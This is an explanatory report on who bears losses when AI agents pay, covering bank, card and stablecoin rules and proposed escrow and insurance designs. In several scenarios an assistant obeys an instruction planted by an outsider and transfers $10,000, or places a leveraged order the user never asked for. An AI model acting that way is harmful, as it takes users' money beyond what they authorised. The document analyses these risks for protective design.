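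Sources disagree about how settled the law is on disputes between users and their banks. Goodwin, a law firm, calls these disputes "largely settled" in the banks' favour. FBT Gibbons, another law firm, also thinks the user probably loses, but sees this as a gap in rules designed for two parties. The Consumer Bankers Association says the existing rules have an "uncertain application" to agent payments, although its members would benefit from Goodwin's reading. Goodwin is probably right about a user who has handed over a banking password. The answer is less clear for agent-specific tokens, and Chargeflow found no CFPB rule or guidance on AI agents as of November 2026.

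The exclusion could hurt the user in the false-description case too. The user had given the server operator permission to make transfers, so if Regulation E applied to the brokerage account, the broker could argue that even the $800 theft was authorised. The user has a better argument in the planted-instruction case because the outsider never had permission, although the assistant that made the transfer did.

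The law firm Dickinson Bradshaw (2026) notes that banks must also correct an "incorrect" transfer. This would help a customer whose bank sent $5,000 when the assistant had asked for $500, but probably not one whose bank sent exactly what the assistant requested.

Wire transfers, which people often use for large sums, follow state law instead. According to Goodwin, an unauthorised order generally still binds the customer if the bank and the customer had agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure and the bank followed it in good faith.

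### What banks now write into their terms

On 24 November 2026, the US bank Wells Fargo added a section on AI agents to its online banking agreement. Under this section, transactions that an agent submits "are deemed to have been initiated and authorized directly by you" (quoted in *Wells Fargo's New Rule*, Faisal, 2026). *Bankerna* (Colliander, 2026) reports that several of the largest US banks have tightened their terms while building their own AI assistants.

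Consumers can't sign away their rights under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, the statute behind Regulation E. Wells Fargo therefore can't use the clause to make customers pay for transfers that the Act treats as unauthorised. But where the law is unclear, the bank can use the clause to argue that the customer granted the agent full authority, and the clause may discourage customers from complaining. California is examining whether such terms unfairly shift losses to customers, according to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026).

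### Credit cards under Regulation Z

Under Regulation Z, which covers credit cards, a cardholder owes at most $50 for an unauthorised payment. A payment is unauthorised only if the person who made it had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder received no benefit. Apparent authority exists when the cardholder's conduct gives others good reason to think that someone may use the card, even if the cardholder and that person have privately agreed limits. The laptop payment is probably authorised, because the shop received a valid order from an assistant to which the user had given a card.

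Credit cardholders can also dispute a charge for goods that they didn't accept or that the shop didn't deliver as agreed, a remedy that Regulation E lacks. The cardholder must notify the issuer within 60 days of the first statement showing the charge, and the issuer has two billing cycles, or 90 days at most, to resolve the dispute.

If the issuer upholds the complaint, it credits the cardholder and then usually recovers the $500 from the shop's bank through a chargeback. The bank takes the money from the shop, which can contest the chargeback with evidence of what the customer approved. The shop normally bears the loss, or its bank does if the shop has closed.

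The laptop matched the shop's description, so a claim that the shop didn't deliver as agreed looks weak. The user might do better to refuse the parcel and argue that they never accepted the goods. Goodwin warns merchants to expect such claims from customers who dislike what an agent chose. If the user has worked on the laptop for a week, the argument will probably fail.

Debit cards fall in between. Regulation E determines the user's legal rights, but the card network's rules may also allow a chargeback, for example when goods never arrive.

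### The rule in the EU and the UK

European payment law treats a card payment or bank transfer as authorised if the customer agreed to it in the way arranged with the payment provider. The next-business-day refund rule from open banking also applies, and the customer has up to 13 months to report an unauthorised payment. The provider bears the loss unless the customer acted fraudulently or with gross negligence, which might include giving an assistant a banking password.

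A UK customer could argue that they consented only to buying a 32-gigabyte laptop, and the bank would reply that the customer had consented to the assistant using the card. In July 2026, HM Treasury, the UK finance ministry, asked whether the rules on consent and liability need to change for payments made by AI agents. It had not published its response by mid-November, according to Chargeflow.

When an assistant buys the wrong laptop, consumer law helps the buyer more than payment law does. Consumers in the EU and the UK can cancel most online purchases of goods within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason, and a shop's no-returns policy doesn't remove this right. The right comes from the sale, so it applies even if the assistant paid in stablecoins, though the buyer still depends on the shop to obey the law and issue the refund.

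The European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. Under its Article 26, consumers could choose whether an agent must ask before every purchase, before some purchases or never, and they would keep their consumer rights in each case. The article doesn't cover financial services, so it wouldn't apply to the currency conversion.

### What the card networks promise

**Visa.** *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026) reports that Visa released a new framework for agent payments on 18 April 2026. According to Chargeflow, the October edition of the rules requires agent platforms to verify the cardholder's identity, buy only by criteria the cardholder has set and keep order confirmations available for at least 120 days. TinyFish, an AI agent company, quotes the rules as holding the cardholder responsible for what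 the platform does "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction". Visa added no dispute procedure for agent purchases, and TinyFish found no separate reason code (the category under which a bank files a chargeback) for them.

The clause on responsibility harms the user less than it appears to, because a network rule can't override Regulation Z. Visa says its rules govern the financial institutions in its system, and it refers cardholders with questions about a transaction to their card issuer. The clause could still make it harder for the issuer to charge the $500 back to the shop's bank, which would give the issuer a reason to resist the user's complaint.

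In April 2026, Mastercard's public transaction rules did not mention agents, according to FBT Gibbons. Under the company's Agent Pay programme, registered agents pay with tokens instead of card numbers. Chargeflow reports that Mastercard's published principles for agent payments don't cover liability or disputes, and neither does its September announcement expanding the programme. The user would therefore have to rely on Regulation Z and the ordinary chargeback rules.

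American Express announced in April 2026 that it would protect customers from mistakes by registered agents. The terms in American Express' *The next generation of commerce* closely fit the laptop case, because they count a purchase that deviates from what the customer authenticated as an agent error. The protection covers the full price plus other reasonable charges caused directly by the error, and is in addition to the usual dispute process.

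To qualify, the customer must have a US credit card issued by American Express, and the agent must have sent American Express the customer's authenticated instruction. The customer must first try to return the item where possible. Claims may fail if the instruction was subjective, such as "the best laptop". An instruction such as "32 gigabytes for under $600" would qualify.

American Express says it will offer the protection "in the future", and it can change these terms at any time. If the protection works as described, it would be the only arrangement among the three networks that makes a payment company pay for an agent's misunderstanding.

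### Disputes under the commerce protocols

OpenAI and the payments company Stripe maintain the Agentic Commerce Protocol, which standardises the checkout between a buyer, an agent and a shop. According to FBT Gibbons, the agent pays with a token that works only for one merchant and one cart total. The token would prevent the assistant from spending $900 or paying a different shop, but not from buying the 16-gigabyte laptop. Since the token is normally linked to a card, the user's dispute would follow the rules for that card.

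OpenAI took the same approach with ChatGPT Wallet, which it launched in November 2026 for US subscribers to its Pro plan. In *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), OpenAI promises to preserve "existing card rewards and protections for eligible disputes", but not to refund a wrong purchase. Shops keep control of returns and customer service, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026).

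Before each purchase, the user reviews the items and the total and approves them with a check such as Face ID. A careful user would notice the 16 gigabytes at this point. A user who didn't would have personally approved the laptop, and the shop could use the record of that approval against them.

Google and the e-commerce company Shopify developed the Universal Commerce Protocol with other companies. It covers purchases from product search to order management, but Hua and colleagues note that such protocols focus on coordinating transactions, not allocating financial liability. Google's payment protocol, AP2, provides signed mandates as evidence but does not cover dispute resolution. Visa accepts payments that start in either OpenAI's or Google's commerce protocol, so the choice of protocol may make little difference to a cardholder's refund.

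### How x402 works

Stablecoin payments can bypass the card networks entirely. The cryptocurrency company Coinbase released x402 in May 2025 and later contributed it to the Linux Foundation, according to API Evangelist's *x402*. The name comes from HTTP status code 402, "Payment Required". Agentic AI Foundation's *402 Payment Required* traces the exchange in the current version, released in December 2025. For the laptop, it would go like this:

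1. The client sends the order without a payment.
2. The server replies with status code 402 and its terms: the price, the token it accepts, the blockchain (the shared ledger that records the payment), the shop's address on that ledger and a time limit.
3. The user's wallet software signs an authorisation for that amount and that address. It includes an expiry time and a number that works only once.
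4. The client sends the order again with the signed authorisation attached.
5. The server checks the signature. A separate company, called a facilitator, usually submits the payment to the blockchain.
6. The server returns the result of the order together with a record of the settlement.

The main payment terms in the server's reply might look like this, with the addresses shortened:

```json
{
  "scheme": "exact",
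  "network": "eip155:8453",
  "amount": "500000000",
  "asset": "0x8335...2913",
  "payTo": "0x1111...1111",
  "maxTimeoutSeconds": 60
}
```

Each coin of USDC, the stablecoin in this example, divides into a million units, so the amount equals $500. A program that misread the units could be wrong by a factor of a million.

x402 can also work inside an MCP tool call. In the foundation's account, the server answers the first call with an ordinary tool result that has `isError` set to true and contains the payment terms. The client repeats the call with the signed authorisation in the `_meta` field, under `x402/payment`, and the settlement record comes back in `_meta` as well. x402's *MCP Transport v2* instead describes a protocol error with the code 402, so two programs built from different descriptions might not understand each other's payment demands.

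Clients normally pass a payment-required error to the model to correct, and the way to correct it is to pay. The host company therefore needs a spending limit or an approval step outside the model. Client-side budget management is outside the scope of the x402 specification.

The single-use number stops the shop from collecting payment twice on the same authorisation. But if a reply gets lost and the assistant places the order again, the wallet may sign a new authorisation with a new number, and the user will pay another $500.

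### What x402 provides for refunds

FBT Gibbons explains that neither the user nor a bank has a right to reverse an x402 payment once it has settled. The shop can choose to send the $500 back, but only as a new payment. The Machine Payments Protocol (MPP) is a rival that can also charge for MCP tool calls. According to MPP's summary, a seller can return money after a charge and a session can automatically refund an unused deposit, but neither feature would force the shop to take back the laptop.

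Many stablecoin issuers can freeze tokens, but they usually act on a court order or a request from law enforcement. They don't offer freezes to customers to settle purchase disputes. The GENIUS Act, the US stablecoin law of 2025, requires issuers to hold reserves and redeem their tokens for dollars, but it creates no right to a refund from a shop.

FBT Gibbons goes further and argues that Regulation E doesn't apply to these payments at all. That may be too broad. According to the CFPB, the regulation counts anyone who directly or indirectly holds a consumer's account as a financial institution. A user whose stablecoins are held by a wallet company could therefore argue that the company must refund a theft. If the user or the assistant holds the keys directly, there may be no institution to ask for a refund.

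### The $500 under each method

The table compares the wrong laptop with two other ways of losing the same $500. It assumes an American user who complains promptly and a shop that won't help. It leaves out the American Express protection and any claim against the host company.

| What went wrong | Credit card | Transfer from a bank account | Stablecoins through x402 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The assistant bought the wrong laptop | The user probably loses $500, but might recover it from the issuer by refusing delivery | The user probably loses $500, unless the payment counts as unauthorised because the assistant exceeded its authority | The user loses $500 |
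| A thief used the user's payment details | The user loses at most $50, and the issuer or the shop bears the rest | The user loses at most $50, and the bank bears the rest unless it recovers the money | The user loses $500, unless a wallet company has to refund it |
| The shop took the money and sent nothing | The issuer refunds the $500 and charges it back to the shop | The user loses $500 | The user loses $500 |

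A credit card protects the user much better than stablecoins do against theft and missing deliveries. The payment method matters least when the assistant has misunderstood the user, which is the failure most specific to AI agents. Worldpay, a payment processor, considers liability largely unresolved for disputes beyond plain fraud.

The user may not get to choose the payment method. The shop's server lists the methods it accepts, and the assistant may pick whichever is cheapest or quickest. A host company could let users restrict the assistant to credit cards, but the assistant then couldn't use tools that accept only stablecoins.

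## Escrow, collateral and underwriting for agent tasks

Refund rules determine who pays after money is lost. Some researchers would rather have companies set money aside before the agent starts, using arrangements from older trades. In escrow, a third party holds a payment and releases it only when agreed conditions are met. Collateral is money that a service provider pledges and can forfeit if the job fails. An underwriter takes on the risk of a loss in return for a fee, called a premium.

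The Agentic Risk Standard (ARS) combines escrow, collateral and underwriting. Wenyue Hua of Microsoft Research published it in April 2026 with co-authors from Columbia University, Google DeepMind, Stanford University, the AI startup t54.ai and Virtuals, which runs its own commerce protocol for agents. The paper presents its views as the authors' own, not their employers'.

t54.ai develops the standard, and its founder, Chandler Fang, is one of the authors. The company has raised $5 million in its first funding round, according to the cryptocurrency news site The Block. The investors include Virtuals Ventures, apparently a sister business of another author's employer. The author from Virtuals may therefore share t54.ai's commercial interest in ARS.

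### How a job runs under the Agentic Risk Standard

ARS treats each task as a job that moves through fixed stages. At each stage, the software accepts only certain signed messages from certain parties. In the currency example, the user is the "requestor", perhaps with an assistant acting for them, and the server operator is the "business agent" that does the work. The other parties are an underwriter and an evaluator, who judges the outcome. Suppose the operator charges a $20 service fee on top of the broker's $100.

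1. The user's assistant describes the task, and the two sides negotiate the terms.
2. Both sides sign the agreement. Every later message must quote its digital fingerprint, so neither side can switch to a different version.
3. The user pays the $20 fee into escrow.
4. The operator asks the underwriter to cover the $10,000. The underwriter either refuses or names a premium and the collateral it wants from the operator.
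5. The user pays the premium, and the operator locks up the collateral.
6. The settlement system releases the $10,000 for the conversion.
7. The operator places the order and submits evidence, such as the broker's receipt.
8. The evaluator compares the evidence with the agreement and passes or fails the job.

If the job passes, the operator receives the $20 and gets its collateral back. If it fails, the user gets the fee back and can also claim for any loss the policy covers. The payout is the smaller of the loss and the policy's limit, so a user who loses $10,000 under a $5,000 limit bears half of the loss.

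The fee and the delegated funds are handled separately because escrow suits only the fee. The $20 fee can stay in escrow until the evaluator has checked the work, but the operator can't convert the $10,000 in delegated funds while it is held there.

*ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026), a related draft standard for escrow in agent jobs on the Ethereum blockchain, illustrates the problem. Bryan Lim of Virtuals also co-wrote the ARS paper. In the standard's example of a token conversion, the fee goes into escrow, but the client's capital goes straight to the provider. If the provider disappears, the client gets back only the fee. If the provider delivers and the evaluator rejects the work, the software returns the converted tokens to the provider, even though they were bought with the client's capital. Either way, a client who had put up $10,000 in capital and a $20 fee would recover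 only the $20.

Under ARS, if a user acts without an assistant, either the user or the underwriter must approve the release of the money. If an assistant acts for the user, the assistant must approve, and so must either the user or the underwriter. A user who has bought cover might therefore not see a second request before the $10,000 leaves. The cover must also be in place or the user must have accepted the risk, and the amount and destination must match the agreement.

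If the underwriter refuses the job, the user declines the premium, or the operator refuses to post collateral, the job stops unless the user signs an override recording that they accept the full risk to the delegated funds. The $20 fee stays in escrow, but nobody has promised to replace the $10,000 if it is lost. A user who signs could be worse off than someone who never used ARS, because the companies could present the signed override as evidence in a later dispute.

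### Above MCP, and only for those who join

ARS deals with money but relies on other systems for permission and transfers. Hua and colleagues show how it could follow an authorisation under AP2 or Verifiable Intent and then pay through x402, which has no escrow of its own. They don't define a version for MCP, but they allow ARS messages to be ordinary signed API calls, so the currency server could offer them as tools without any change to MCP. The server's `convert_currency` tool might then require a job number and place an order only after the settlement system had released the money. The evaluator could use the `order_id` in the tool's reply to find the broker's records.

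As with MCP, publishing the standard doesn't oblige anyone to pay. The user needs an operator willing to sign the agreement and post collateral, and an underwriter that has capital and, in most countries, an insurance licence. The parties also need a custodian for the money and an evaluator they all accept. The broker doesn't have to sign, but someone must be able to get trustworthy records from it.

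The user would also have to withdraw the server's standing permission to make transfers. Otherwise, in the planted-instruction case, the model could call `transfer_funds` outside the job, where the loss wouldn't be covered. If every transfer had to go through ARS, the outsider's account wouldn't match the destination in the agreement, so the system would refuse to release the money.

Who holds which role matters most in the wrong-order case. If the host company has signed as the business agent, the leveraged bet breaks its agreement with the user. But if the assistant is acting for the user and mistakenly writes a leveraged position into the agreement, the operator who opens that position has done what it promised, so the evaluator passes the job and the user has no claim. The user's best chance to notice the mistake is when they sign for the premium.

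### What the cover would cost

For their simulation, Hua and colleagues price the cover with a simple model, which in slightly rearranged form is:

```text
Estimated risk:   r = p × (1 − fn) + (1 − p) × fp
Collateral:       D = M / (1 + e^(−s × (r − m)))
Premium:          P = r × (M − D) × (1 + λ)
```

M is the amount at risk, and p is the true probability of a failure that loses it. The underwriter doesn't know p exactly. Its false-negative rate, fn, is the share of bad jobs it mistakes for good ones, and its false-positive rate, fp, is the share of good jobs it mistakes for bad ones.

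The required collateral follows an S-shaped curve. At the midpoint, m, the operator must post half the amount, and a higher steepness, s, makes the requirement rise more sharply around that point. The premium covers the expected loss on the part the collateral doesn't cover, plus a loading, λ, for the underwriter's costs, capital and profit.

The $10,000 conversion has a 5% chance of failure, and the collateral formula uses a midpoint of 0.15 and a steepness of 20. If the underwriter estimates the risk perfectly, r is also 0.05 and the exponential term is e², or about 7.39. The collateral is $10,000 divided by 8.39, or about $1,192. That leaves $8,808 exposed, and 5% of that is a premium of about $440 before any loading.

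A 20% loading raises the premium to about $528. The user's expected loss is $500, so a risk-neutral user, who cares only about averages, would decline. Many people would still pay an extra $28 to avoid a one-in-twenty chance of losing $10,000. In the paper's model, a user with a risk aversion of 1.1, rather than the default of 1, would buy the cover because they would treat the expected loss as $550.

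The unloaded premium is below $500 only because the operator's collateral absorbs part of the loss. A risk-neutral user will therefore accept a loading of up to D / (M − D), the collateral divided by the amount it leaves exposed. With the same settings, that limit varies enormously:

| Chance of failure | Expected loss | Collateral | Premium without loading | Highest loading the user would accept |
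| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | $100 | $573 | $94 | 6% |
| 5% | $500 | $1,192 | $440 | 14% |
| 15% | $1,500 | $5,000 | $750 | 100% |
| 25% | $2,500 | $8,808 | $298 | 739% |

As the loading rises, the safest jobs drop out first. The riskiest job in the table has a lower premium than the 5% job because the operator has to post nearly the whole amount as collateral. An operator that expects to fail a quarter of the time would probably decline the job.

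*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, a 2026 paper on pricing agent risk from records of agents' behaviour, estimates that if insurers charged every customer the same price, those using agents for low-risk work would subsidise financial operations by $17,000 to $20,000 per episode and then leave the pool. The paper also advises against ordinary underwriting for agents that set themselves new goals, because insurers have no comparable history on which to base a price.

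### Small errors and reliable agents

Estimation errors can also price users out. Suppose the underwriter has a false-positive rate of 0.02 and a false-negative rate of 0.1. For the 5% job, its estimate rises to 6.4%, the collateral to $1,519 and the unloaded premium to about $543. The risk-neutral user now declines even without a loading. The underwriter's true expected cost is $424, so it is overcharging by $119.

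The problem is worse for reliable agents. If the conversion fails one time in a thousand, the expected loss is $10 and the correct premium is about $9.50. With the same two error rates, the underwriter would charge $194, nearly twice the broker's fee. Almost all of that price comes from the 2% of good jobs that the underwriter mistakes for bad ones.

Hua and colleagues acknowledge that the hard part is modelling the risk, not moving the money. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that actuarial models will keep lagging behind systems that change this quickly.

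### What the simulation can show

The simulation runs 5,000 separate jobs. The amounts are mostly small, with a median of about $55, and the average chance of failure is 15%. Each failed job loses the whole amount. Each user estimates the risk from a noisy sample of 100 past jobs and buys cover if the cover looks cheaper than the expected loss.

The probability that a provider posts collateral falls from 90% when the underwriter asks for almost nothing to 10% when it asks for the full amount. If the provider refuses, the user has a 50% chance of going ahead without cover. Under these rules, the operator in the $10,000 conversion would post the $1,192 about 80% of the time. Roughly 10% of such jobs would proceed uncovered, and the other 10% would not take place.

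With perfect risk estimates, the results change as follows when the loading rises from 0 to 1 (that is, from no mark-up to a doubling of the premium):

| Measure | No loading | Loading of 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Users who adopt cover | 44.6% | 12.6% |
| Reduction in users' measured losses | 61% | 24% |

**The simulation leaves premiums out of users' losses.** It records a loss of zero for every user whose failed job was covered, whatever they paid for the cover. In the worked example without a loading, the user pays $440 to avoid an expected loss of $500, so the average gain is $60, or 12% of that loss. With the 20% loading, the user instead loses $28 on average. The 61% figure therefore measures how much of the loss moved away from users when jobs failed, and users take back part of it through premiums. Users still benefit from swapping a rare large loss for a smaller certain cost, but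 the simulation doesn't measure that benefit.

The user's average gain of $60 comes entirely from collateral that operators forfeit, because without a loading the underwriter pays out on average what it takes in. Operators would probably raise their fees to recover some of that cost, but the model leaves this out.

**The underwriter's deficit is weak evidence that it needs a loading.** At zero loading, the underwriter ended the run with a balance of minus 1,412. Hua and colleagues conclude that fair premiums don't cover the rare large losses and that the underwriter needs a loading. But in this part of the simulation the underwriter knows the true probability of failure and charges exactly that probability times its exposure, so its expected gain on every insured job is zero. One run with a fixed random seed will end above or below zero by chance.

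A single job could account for the whole deficit. The typical amount is $55, but the largest of 5,000 draws from the paper's distribution would usually be around $4,000. If that job failed with little collateral behind it, the underwriter would lose more than the 1,412 deficit on it alone. Running the simulation many times with different seeds would show whether the deficit persists.

The conclusion about loadings is still sensible. An underwriter has salaries and other costs to pay, and one that only breaks even on average will go bust after a long enough run of bad luck. The balance was 3,419 with a loading of 0.1 and peaked at 9,431 with a loading of 0.6.

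**Some of the best results depend on an insolvent underwriter.** Users' losses fell by up to 91% when the underwriter rarely raised false alarms but missed most real risks. When the underwriter missed every risk and raised no false alarms, the formula gave an estimated risk of zero, so cover was free and 82% of users took it. The underwriter's balance fell to minus 67,483, but the simulation kept paying claims in full. A real underwriter would have run out of money, and later claimants would have received little or nothing.

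With perfect estimates, the system prevented between 12% and 23% of failures. The paper attributes this to collateral discouraging risky jobs. But the simulation assumes that riskier jobs require more collateral, that providers refuse more often when collateral is higher, and that half of the refused jobs don't go ahead. These assumptions guarantee some reduction in failures. Whether real providers would react this way is unknown, and the simulation assigns no value to the prevented jobs that would have succeeded.

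Hua and colleagues say they didn't try to match real-world rates. The 15% failure rate, the providers' reactions and the users' decisions are all assumptions. The simulation also treats failures as independent, whereas a fault in a popular model could affect thousands of jobs on the same day. Trout and colleagues report that three model providers account for over 80% of deployments. The simulation can show how the parts of the design interact, but underwriters can't use it to set prices, and users can't use it to estimate their savings.

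### Paying for broken promises

ARS is meant to cover a user's loss, while a second proposal pays a fixed sum when an agent breaks a rule. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) describes the design and a working version of it. The lead author is Cheng Hua of Carnegie Mellon University, not Wenyue Hua of the ARS paper.

The agent's provider makes promises that software can check, such as "no transfers to accounts outside the approved list". It puts money for payouts into a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that pays according to fixed rules. As the agent works, the software around it records every tool call and sends the user a signed fingerprint of the record so far.

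A user who suspects a broken promise files a claim and posts a bond. The company then has three days to send the record to an independent verifier. If the record shows a violation, the user receives the fixed payout and gets the bond back. If it doesn't, the company keeps the bond. The user also wins if the company misses the deadline or sends a record that doesn't match the fingerprints, which gives the company a strong reason to preserve the evidence.

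The fixed payout may be far from the actual loss. If the payout is $1,000, the user who lost $10,000 in the planted-instruction case and the user who lost $199 to a repeated order each get $1,000. The reserve can also run out. A company that knows how to make its own agent misbehave could file claims against itself and empty the reserve before its customers can claim, though everyone could see that it had.

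### Repairing the damage first

*Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes Recourse, a system for damage that can be at least partly undone. An operator posts a bond for one type of action on one resource, such as deletions in a particular database. If the agent deletes too much, software first restores what it can from a backup. The bond then pays for the remaining damage, up to a cap, using a formula the operator set in advance. In the paper's database example, the cap is $1,000 and the bond is $10,000, enough for ten claims at the cap.

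In tests with artificial faults, Recourse cut uncompensated harm by about half compared with permission checks and local repairs alone. An ordinary company holding the bond would have cut it by exactly the same amount, because both versions used the same payout rule. The blockchain adds no money, but it stops the operator from simply refusing to pay and lets outsiders challenge a claim.

Recourse excludes irreversible transfers, data leaks and losses that nobody can cap in advance. It suits deleted files better than stolen money. The table applies all three designs to the currency example, assuming that the necessary companies have joined and written suitable terms:

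| Case | Agentic Risk Standard | Verifiable agent insurance | Recourse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong order, $10,000 | Pays if the leverage breaks the signed agreement | Pays a fixed sum if the host company promised no leverage without approval | Probably excluded |
| False description, $800 | Pays, and the operator's $1,192 collateral is enough to cover it | Probably nothing, because the record contains only the server's false figures | Probably excluded |
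| Planted instruction, $10,000 | Blocks the transfer if all transfers go through the job | Pays a fixed sum if the account wasn't on the approved list | Excluded |
| Repeated order, $199 | Prevents it, because the system releases $10,000 only once per job | Pays a fixed sum if the host company promised not to repeat orders | Converts the money back and pays the $199 |

The false-description entry for ARS assumes that the evaluator sees the broker's own records. The operator supplies the evidence for its own job, and an operator willing to steal $800 would probably also forge a receipt.

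### When the judge is wrong

Wenyue Hua told Lichtenberg that under ARS "user protection is deterministic, not probabilistic". The payment rules are deterministic once the evaluator has reached a verdict, but the verdict can be wrong. The simulation doesn't test for wrong verdicts, because it reveals the true outcome of every job.

The Carnegie Mellon experiments give a better idea of how often an automatic judge might err. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues tested their system on recorded agent runs from three collections of test tasks. It detected at least one violation in 63.6% of the 709 runs that contained any and raised a false alarm in 6.7% of the 298 that contained none.

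Detection rates varied widely by type of task. On tasks where attackers planted instructions, the system caught 92% to 94% of successful attacks, partly because the researchers had written rules against those specific attacks, such as a ban on a particular phishing link. On customer-service tasks, it caught only 16% to 19% of the runs with violations, because users had given or refused consent in ordinary conversation, which the rules couldn't process. When the researchers made the agents record consent in a structured form, detection on those tasks rose to between 58% and 63%, and the overall rate rose to 79.8%. False alarms rose slightly, to 7.4%.

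The reference labels are themselves uncertain. For two of the three collections, three language models labeled the runs by majority vote. In a sample of 30 runs from each, the labels matched human judgments in 27 cases for one collection and 24 for the other.

Error rates like these would be a serious problem for ARS, because its evaluator judges every job. Suppose 1,000 conversions each have a 5% chance of failing, and the evaluator uses a checker with the original error rates. It would catch 32 of about 50 failures and miss 18. It would also wrongly reject about 64 of the 950 successful conversions. About two-thirds of the rejected jobs would have been done correctly, yet their operators would lose their fees and might forfeit collateral. A checker designed for currency orders could do much better, since the amount, currency and deadline are easy to verify.

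The bond in the Carnegie Mellon design discourages people from exploiting false alarms. If a baseless claim for $800 has a 6.7% chance of success, the bond must exceed about $57 to make such claims unprofitable on average. A larger bond would also deter honest users, who can't be sure the verifier will recognise the violation.

### Who checks the judge?

Crapis and colleagues have one evaluator per job, who may be the client, make the final decision to approve or reject the work. They warn that a malicious evaluator can decide arbitrarily, and their draft has no dispute procedure. For valuable jobs, they suggest choosing evaluators by reputation or requiring them to put up a stake.

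In the reputation registry they recommend, ERC-8004, most identities never become active agents, according to *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026). On Ethereum, 53% of identities lack even the link that should lead to the agent's details.

Developers have proposed other safeguards in the draft's discussion thread, *ERC-8183*. One is AgentBond, which, according to a post there, runs on a test network and lets two out of three reviewers settle a dispute after examining the input, the agent's script and the output. If each reviewer errs 10% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. But if the operator has forged the receipt, all three may make the same mistake.

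Another participant in the *ERC-8183* thread favours assigning evaluators at random, so that a client can't choose a friendly one, and making them forfeit a stake for bad decisions. The stake has to exceed what an evaluator could gain by cheating. An evaluator with $1,000 at stake could still profit from a $2,000 bribe, and the $10,000 in the currency example would be enough to cover that bribe.

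Recourse relies on outsiders to challenge claims. A claim goes through unless someone challenges it within a set period, and a challenger must post a bond. In tests by Bindschaedler and colleagues, losses grew to about five times their normal level when claims were inflated and nobody challenged them. When challengers colluded, the system wrongly rejected 58% of claims.

Small claims attract few challengers. If both sides post $20 and checking the evidence costs $5, a challenge is worthwhile only if the challenger is more than 62.5% sure of winning. Few people would watch for inflated $199 claims on those terms, and an operator may find it cheaper to pay some of these claims than to contest them.

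Hua and colleagues leave open which failures software should settle, which need a human judge and which belong in court. If the evaluator wrongly passes a job and the user loses $10,000, the user may still be able to sue under the signed agreement, which would at least name the operator, the underwriter and the test for success.

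## Failure rates, recorded losses and insurance

To price cover for the currency conversion, an insurer needs to know how often such jobs lose money and how much. Hua and colleagues assumed a 15% failure rate for their simulation. Real evidence comes from benchmark scores, bug reports and publicised accidents, all of it gathered for other purposes.

### How often agents fail with real MCP servers

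*DynamicMCPBench* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, July 2026) tested 24 models on 750 tasks using tools from 121 live MCP servers. To create the tasks, an AI agent pursued a goal on the real servers while software recorded what it did. A model then turned each successful run into a list of effects that any correct solution must produce, such as a call to a suitable tool or a certain value in a result. Some tasks also list forbidden actions, such as changing the wrong file, and a model that takes one fails the task outright. The tested models all received recorded replies, so they worked under the same conditions. A model solved a task only if it succeeded in all three attempts.

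The best model solved 51% of the tasks and the worst 7%. GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, came second with 50.3%. Of the tasks, 31% were not solved by any model. Average scores fell from 39% on tasks that needed a chain of one or two tools to 13% on those that needed five or more. The currency conversion would be one of the short tasks. AI companies have released stronger models since July, so today's best score is probably higher.

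The scoring is harsh in some respects. The strongest models score seven or eight points higher if a single attempt counts. A model also fails if it takes a route that is not in the recorded run, because the software has no stored reply for it. People who reviewed one model's 750 results agreed with the automatic grader on 74% of them. They agreed with about 95% of the passes, so most of the disagreement was over runs the grader had failed.

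In another respect, the test is easier, because each model starts with the tools it needs and only a few distractors. When the models had to find those tools in a catalogue of 1,168, accuracy fell by 16 to 23 percentage points.

### Why a failure rate is not a loss rate

To estimate losses from the benchmark's failure rates, an insurer would also need to know exposure (the amount at risk), severity (how much of it a failure destroys), detection (whether anyone notices in time) and reversal (how much someone can recover), none of which the benchmark measures. If the insurer treated the best model's 49% failure rate as a loss rate, it would expect to lose $4,900 on every $10,000 conversion, which assumes that each failure loses the full amount and nothing is recovered.

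Only 12% of the benchmark's tasks change anything on a server, and the rest read data. Out of 1,000 tasks, a model with a 49% failure rate would fail 490. If it failed both kinds of task at the same rate, about 59 of those failures would be on tasks that change something.

The next steps use invented numbers. Suppose the model makes a wrong change in 30 of those 59 cases and no change in the others. Users stop 20 of the 30 at a confirmation prompt, and the broker reverses another four. That leaves six losses, or 0.6% of all tasks. The average loss per task is about $1.19 if each loss costs $199, and $60 if each costs $10,000.

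A passing score can also hide a loss. The benchmark allows extra calls, so a model that placed the same conversion twice could still pass unless the task listed the second order as forbidden. The grader also checks what tools report but not the user's account, so a currency tool could keep $800 and still pass if it returned the right figures.

*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* likewise argues that a pass-or-fail result doesn't show the value at risk, whether a policy would cover the loss, or how bad the rare worst cases are. It proposes scoring each action an agent takes, mainly by how hard it is to undo, and combining the score with what the customer has at stake. In a test on 5,000 recorded coding runs, the score ranked the more dangerous of two runs higher about 64% of the time, compared with 68% for a neural network and 50% for chance. The paper's dollar loss figures come from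 simulated customers because, it says, no histories of settled insurance claims for AI agents exist yet.

### Faults in MCP software

Some failures come from bugs in MCP servers rather than from the model. *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (Taraghi, Morovati and Khomh, first published in March 2026) examined such bugs. The study found 13,555 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that used MCP's Python kit. Removing unpopular projects, tutorials and other unsuitable ones left 279 projects with 9,742 closed reports.

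A language model picked out the bug reports in English and discarded those closed as duplicate, outdated or impossible to reproduce, which left 3,282. The researchers grouped these by topic and found 407 that concerned MCP. Two of the researchers read all 407 and set aside 24 whose cause or authenticity they couldn't establish. They gave the remaining 383 a total of 419 labels, since some reports described several faults.

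| Where the fault lies | Labels | Share | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
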